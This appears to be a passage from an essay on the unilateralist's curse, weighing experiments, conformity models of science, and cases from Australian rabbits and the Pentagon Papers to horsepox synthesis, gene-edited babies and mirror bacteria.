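It is harder to say whether people also rely too much on their own judgement outside the laboratory. In most of these games everyone's signal is equally accurate, so anyone who consistently prefers her own is making a mistake. A scientist who refuses to give way to her colleagues may look just as stubborn, but she may have better data, and the experiments cannot show how often such refusals are justified.

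The fear of blame may be much stronger in real cases. A player who opens an empty box loses at most a dollar, whereas a leader who damages the climate could lose office and face lawsuits from many countries. The scenario studies come closer to real decisions because their participants make such decisions for a living, but a doctor who responds to a scenario harms no patient and is not held accountable. Real stakes could make professionals more cautious than the experiments suggest, and the laboratory results do not show whether they would then be too cautious or still not cautious enough.

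People in real disputes can usually talk to one another, but many of these experiments forbid it. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let groups discuss their evidence before voting. Members mostly revealed what they knew, and decisions improved under every voting rule tested, including unanimity. If all twenty governments shared their evidence openly, few of them would need to reason about the decisive case. The experiments that forbid discussion are most relevant where people cannot consult one another.

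For such cases, Baldava reports that Lewis and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can act. This works even if nobody reasons any better. With the thresholds players typically use for a one-cent prize, cutting the group from twenty to three would reduce the chance that someone wrongly opens B from 69% to 17%. Three players would miss the prize in B about 19% of the time, which twenty players almost never do, but the overall error rate would still fall from 35% to 18%.

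## What the record of lone action shows

Laboratory groups do badly when their least cautious members decide for everyone. Outside the laboratory, though, many people who acted against the judgement of their peers are now considered heroes. Bostrom and colleagues raised this objection to their own principle. They conceded that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone in the past had followed the principle, because much of what people now count as progress began with someone whose contemporaries were hostile to it.

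Bostrom and colleagues' working paper gives Galileo as an example. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun, which they call embarrassing. The published article leaves Galileo out and relies on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

There are many other examples. Harriet Tubman led enslaved people out of the American South, and Oskar Schindler saved more than a thousand Jews from the Nazis. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false, and reported a fault instead of an attack.

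Critics can further argue that people who try something new already risk ridicule, lawsuits, lost funding and sometimes prison, and that a rule in favor of hesitating would be another obstacle. They can also say that where lone action is dangerous, as with weapons technology, the particular dangers are usually well known. Anyone who wants to stop it can then argue from those dangers, without a general rule about how many people could act.

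That last suggestion doesn't account for who is likely to act. The person about to go ahead alone has usually heard about the dangers and thinks they are smaller than everyone else does, so more argument about them is least likely to persuade her. The others' refusals give her a separate reason for doubt.

Several of the heroes were also not in unilateralist situations. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many others could have done what Galileo did, or that everyone involved was seeking the common good. People who did not help Tubman or Schindler were mostly afraid, indifferent or on the other side, so their inaction was not evidence that the rescues would do harm. Petrov held back from a step that might have started a war. These distinctions weaken the objection, but someone applying the principle in a hurry may miss them, and a sound principle can do harm if people often misapply it.

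### Remembered successes, luck and obedience

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that lone action may look better than it was because people remember the successes. Suppose 20 of 100 lone initiatives did good and 80 did harm, and historians write about half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures. Their books would contain ten successes and four failures, so lone action would seem to have worked 71% of the time.

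A researcher could test this by listing initiatives before knowing how they turned out, such as every project that a review board rejected and someone then carried out elsewhere. Judging whether each did more good than harm would be harder. In 1979 staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which apparently only four governments knew. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon, but thought nuclear secrecy did more harm. More than thirty years later, Bostrom and colleagues still thought it might be too soon to say whether the decision was wrong.

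Judging the record of lone action requires weighing the size of its successes and failures as well as counting them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. If each success is worth 10 units and each failure loses 1, then 20 successes and 80 failures leave the world 120 units better off, and the critics are right about the past even though most lone initiatives failed. If the failures are the extreme cases, lone action can do net harm even when most initiatives succeed.

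Another reply in the working paper is that humanity was lucky. Foolish bets sometimes win, but they don't usually keep winning for centuries. Suppose there were a hundred lone initiatives, each with a 40% chance of paying off. If they were independent, the chance that more than half would pay off would be less than 2%. But if they all depended on whether science and invention would turn out well for people, they amounted to one large bet with a 40% chance of winning. This seems hard to test, since there is only one history to examine.

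The remaining reply is that people in the past were far too obedient, so the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of lone action. If that is right, we should find that lone action worked best where deference was strongest, and works less well where people win prizes for originality. Bostrom and colleagues think that deference in science has weakened since the Enlightenment, so the curse may be more dangerous there now than ever.

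They offer this as a plausible guess, and there is some evidence against it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) cites a well-known 1951 experiment in which people who heard their peers give an obviously wrong answer went along with it about 30% of the time. Hundreds of later studies found the same tendency, though its strength varies between cultures. Which reply is correct affects what people should do now. If past lone action turned out well by luck, they should adopt the principle now, but if it turned out well because it offset too much obedience, they should first find out how much of that obedience remains in their own field.

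### When a research community conforms

Ignaz Semmelweis is the critics' best example from medicine. In 1846 he joined a maternity clinic in Vienna where student doctors delivered the babies and about 10% of the mothers died of childbed fever. In the clinic next door, staffed by trainee midwives, 3% to 4% died. He suspected that the students were carrying something from the corpses they dissected, and when he made them wash their hands, the death rate fell sharply. Other doctors took offence and rejected the practice.

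Weatherall and O'Connor built a model of how this can happen. In the main version, ten scientists repeatedly choose between two treatments. One works 50% of the time and the other 55%, but nobody knows which is better. Each scientist sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and learns from them by Bayes' rule. She also likes to do what her colleagues do, so she values treatment A at

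expected success rate of A + *k* × (colleagues using A − colleagues using B),

and values B in the corresponding way. The number *k* measures how much she cares about fitting in. When *k* is 0.1, a majority of one among her colleagues counts as much as a difference of 20 percentage points between the treatments, which is four times the real difference.

With no pressure to conform, the scientists all settled on the better treatment 96% of the time. With *k* at 0.1, they did so only 55% of the time. They did worse when there were more treatments to choose from. When *k* was 0.5, they found the best of three treatments 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time, both close to chance. Without conformity, they still found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

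With *k* at 1, everyone used the same treatment in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. In the rest, some scientists privately preferred the other treatment and never tried it. That is uncomfortably close to "comply in action, defy in thought". In the model, scientists learn only from treatments that somebody uses, so a belief nobody acts on produces no evidence that could change anyone's mind.

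Conformity did less harm when the better treatment was much better, and when each scientist had few colleagues to conform to. In a ring, where each scientist has only two neighbours, the group chose correctly 87% of the time at a *k* of 0.1. Adding one scientist connected to everyone in the ring lowered this to 57%. Strong conformity can help, however, if everyone is connected to everyone else and scientists occasionally ignore the pressure, because it stops the group from settling on one answer too early. Weatherall and O'Connor also accept the philosopher Kevin Zollman's earlier result that following the majority helps when people can share only their opinions and not their evidence.

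They do not claim to have explained Semmelweis's failure. His colleagues may simply have found his theory implausible, or distrusted his data because they thought him odd.

A community can suffer even if nobody in it cares about fitting in. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) models scientists who repeatedly choose which theory to test and can see their colleagues' results. Suppose a scientist working alone tests a random theory with probability about 1/*n* at stage *n*, and otherwise tests whichever has done best so far. Her random tests become rare, but their expected number grows without limit, so she eventually finds the best theory. Now suppose she has one equally active colleague. With twice the evidence, she sensibly cuts her rate of random testing to 1/*n*². She can then expect to run fewer than two random tests, however long she works. If her colleague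 reasons the same way, both may settle permanently on a worse theory.

A community of stubborn scientists can succeed where each of them might fail alone. Suppose each scientist either tests her favourite theory, with probability 1/*n*, or works on whichever has done best so far. Alone, she may never try a theory that is better than both. But Mayo-Wilson and colleagues proved that if every theory has at least one such supporter and news can travel between them, the whole community ends up working on the best one. The theorem concerns the very long run and doesn't show how long this takes. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, also urge scepticism about claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They think some of this behaviour is better understood as cooperation.

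These models give good reason to protect dissent in research, but less reason to tolerate lone action that affects everyone. A doctor who washed her hands did not force any other doctor to do so, and she could stop if she was wrong. A government that releases aerosols chooses for every other government as well. The models give the leader in the climate case reason to keep studying aerosols after the others decline, run trials small enough to be harmless, and publish the results. If all research stops because nineteen governments declined, nobody will find out whether they were right.

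### Where institutions already catch mistakes

Armstrong argues that courts, markets, elections and universities do not need every participant to reason well, because they set biased people against one another and the contest often produces good results. Most new businesses are based on an idea that other people think is worthless, and those people are usually right. The curse is therefore a good reason for a founder to expect to fail, but not a reason for society to discourage founders. He compares this to the Burkean view, named after the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that long-standing institutions contain lessons nobody could have worked out alone.

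The argument holds only where some institution has faced the problem before. In the three areas where Armstrong thinks the curse matters most, existing safeguards fall short for different reasons.

Some virologists alter influenza viruses to learn how they might become more dangerous. When critics raised the risk of an escape, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and the general value of knowledge. Those safeguards were developed for ordinary research, and there is no reason to expect them to work for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Data on such disasters are also scarce, so estimates vary widely depending on which model each person prefers. If five agents each act on their own estimate of an action whose true value is −1, doubling their typical error raises the chance that at least one of them acts from 58% to 84%.

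In the 1920s no government could police pollution effectively, so nothing protected the public from the decisions of the designer of leaded petrol. Armstrong concludes that the designer should have taken much more care. The same applies today wherever companies know their regulator is corrupt or captured.

Regulators usually act only after a new technology is on the market. That is tolerable if they can still withdraw it, as they often can with a small company's product. A very large technology company can reach so many people at once that a popular but harmful product may be impossible to remove, so the company has more reason to distrust its own first estimate. In 2016, Armstrong thought future artificial intelligence would belong to all three areas.

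His argument is also a partial answer to the historical objection. Many admired mavericks worked where other people could test, ignore or reverse what they did, so their success is weak evidence about actions that nobody can test first or reverse afterwards.

### Five cases

Nobody has a fair sample of lone initiatives, so we have to rely on individual cases, and asking the same questions about each one helps. The five cases below are the release of rabbits in Australia, Ellsberg's leak, the laboratory reconstruction of the horsepox virus, the first gene-edited babies, and the current effort to stop anyone from creating mirror-image bacteria.

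| Case | Who else could act? | Had they judged the same question? | Did they judge independently? | What did the dissenter alone know? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, 1859 | Many people | No sign of it | No verdicts to compare | Nothing relevant | No |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | Colleagues with access | Probably few, on the merits | Doubtful: same employer and same duty of secrecy | Nothing his colleagues could not read | No |
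| Horsepox, published 2018 | Other skilled laboratories; other journals | Only in part | Unclear | That the method worked | The virus, yes; the publication, no |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories | Yes, publicly | Partly | Only his own unpublished results | No |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Yes, in detail | Partly: many rely on one report | No lone actor so far | Probably not |

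In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped from England to Australia, where there were almost none in the wild. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would offer a touch of home and some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues rightly use this as a clear example of lone action that went wrong.

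Austin's import of rabbits is a less clear example of the curse. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" reports that many others could have imported rabbits, but not that anyone had considered it and decided against it. Austin therefore had no refusals to learn from, only the fact that others could act. He also had little need of the principle, because if the possible loss was a thousand times the value of some hunting, he should have been more than 99.9% sure that the rabbits would do no harm before importing them, even if nobody else in Australia could have done so.

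Ellsberg's colleagues with the necessary clearance could also have leaked the Pentagon Papers, but did not. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of them thought a leak would not serve the common good. They recognize that the principle would then have required Ellsberg to keep quiet, and they avoid this result by counting the opinions of people outside the government.

A simpler answer may be that the colleagues' silence meant little. Governments give clearance to people who keep secrets, and a leaker risks prison. Suppose that thirty colleagues could have leaked the papers, and that each would stay silent 98% of the time if a leak would do good and 99.9% of the time if it would do harm. Their silence would lower a dissenter's confidence that a leak would do good only from 90% to 83%. This does not show that Ellsberg was right. His colleagues could read everything he had read, so he had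 to rely on his own judgement of what the public ought to know, and he could not take the documents back. But if his colleagues were mostly obeying a rule, the principle gave him little reason to change his mind.

In January 2018 a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans published a paper describing how it had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that had apparently died out in nature, from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. The team hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but critics feared that the same method could help someone recreate smallpox, a related virus.

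Making the horsepox virus and publishing the method were separate decisions, with different peers. Other laboratories had the skill to make the virus, but most may have had no use for it. For publication, the peers were journal editors, and two journals reportedly rejected the paper before a third accepted it. But editors can also reject a paper because it isn't novel enough, so the rejections don't necessarily mean they thought it was dangerous.

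The team's best defence was that the result surprised few experts. Other scientists had built poliovirus without a natural template in 2002, so publishing the horsepox work revealed less than it seemed to. But each researcher can use this defence in turn, and a series of small disclosures may add up to a large one. The United States has since tightened its rules. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers, a federal policy on dangerous research now covers the reconstruction of extinct or eradicated agents, which may rule out federal money for a similar project.

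In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Many laboratories had the tools to attempt this, and scientists had already discussed it. An international summit in 2015 had concluded that it would be irresponsible to proceed before resolving the safety questions and reaching broad agreement in society.

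Of the five cases, He Jiankui's counts most clearly in favour of the principle. His peers had publicly refused to take the same action and explained why. Even if the whole field counted as only five independent judges, each right 80% of the time, their refusals would lower a dissenter's confidence from 90% to about 1%. He had no independently checked evidence, because he worked largely in secret. The possible benefit was small, since doctors already had other ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. The girls may also pass the genetic changes on to their own children. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, which may deter others but could not undo those changes.

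In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check recognise molecules by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect a wide range of plants and animals and spread with little to stop it.

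Nobody can make such a bacterium yet, and the scientists estimated in 2024 that it was at least a decade away. Unlike in the other four cases, the peers have declined before any of them is able to act. Two of the 38, writing in Think Global Health in 2025, reported that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology, and that as far as they knew all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The refusals of those who had worked towards it deserve extra weight because they had hoped to succeed.

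The refusals are not independent, though. The original warning rests on one technical report, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a joint appeal after a single meeting at Asilomar. The US National Academies have examined the subject separately and published workshop proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), but any group that studies the question now has to start from much the same evidence.

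Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argues in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. He and others think it is too early to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Those who signed the appeal also want work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because it may lead to useful drugs. The dispute is about how early to stop, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that scientists have not agreed on the point.

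Restraint has started to become policy, but unevenly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2026 the United States adopted ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The CITI Program notes that the policy does not ban privately funded work and that such a ban would require a new law. Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore at the end of September 2026, and The Straits Times reported afterwards that no binding global ban exists.

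In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living components to assemble a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but the same skills would help someone build one. BBC Science Focus quotes a warning from the United Nations' scientific advisory board that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" to build a mirror cell.

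The unilateralist's curse depends on how many laboratories are able to build a mirror bacterium. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that doing so would be safe and worthwhile. With twenty laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 18%, and with two hundred it is 87%. Built-in safeguards would not help much. Two scientists warn in Think Global Health that someone with moderate training could remove a bacterium's engineered dependence on a nutrient found only in laboratories.

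The Asilomar appeal allows for the possibility that a dissenter is right. It asks that nobody create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This will be hard to demonstrate, because some of the feared effects cannot be confirmed without making the organism. A laboratory that believes the danger is exaggerated would have to argue from experiments on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and let others check the results before building anything that can reproduce.
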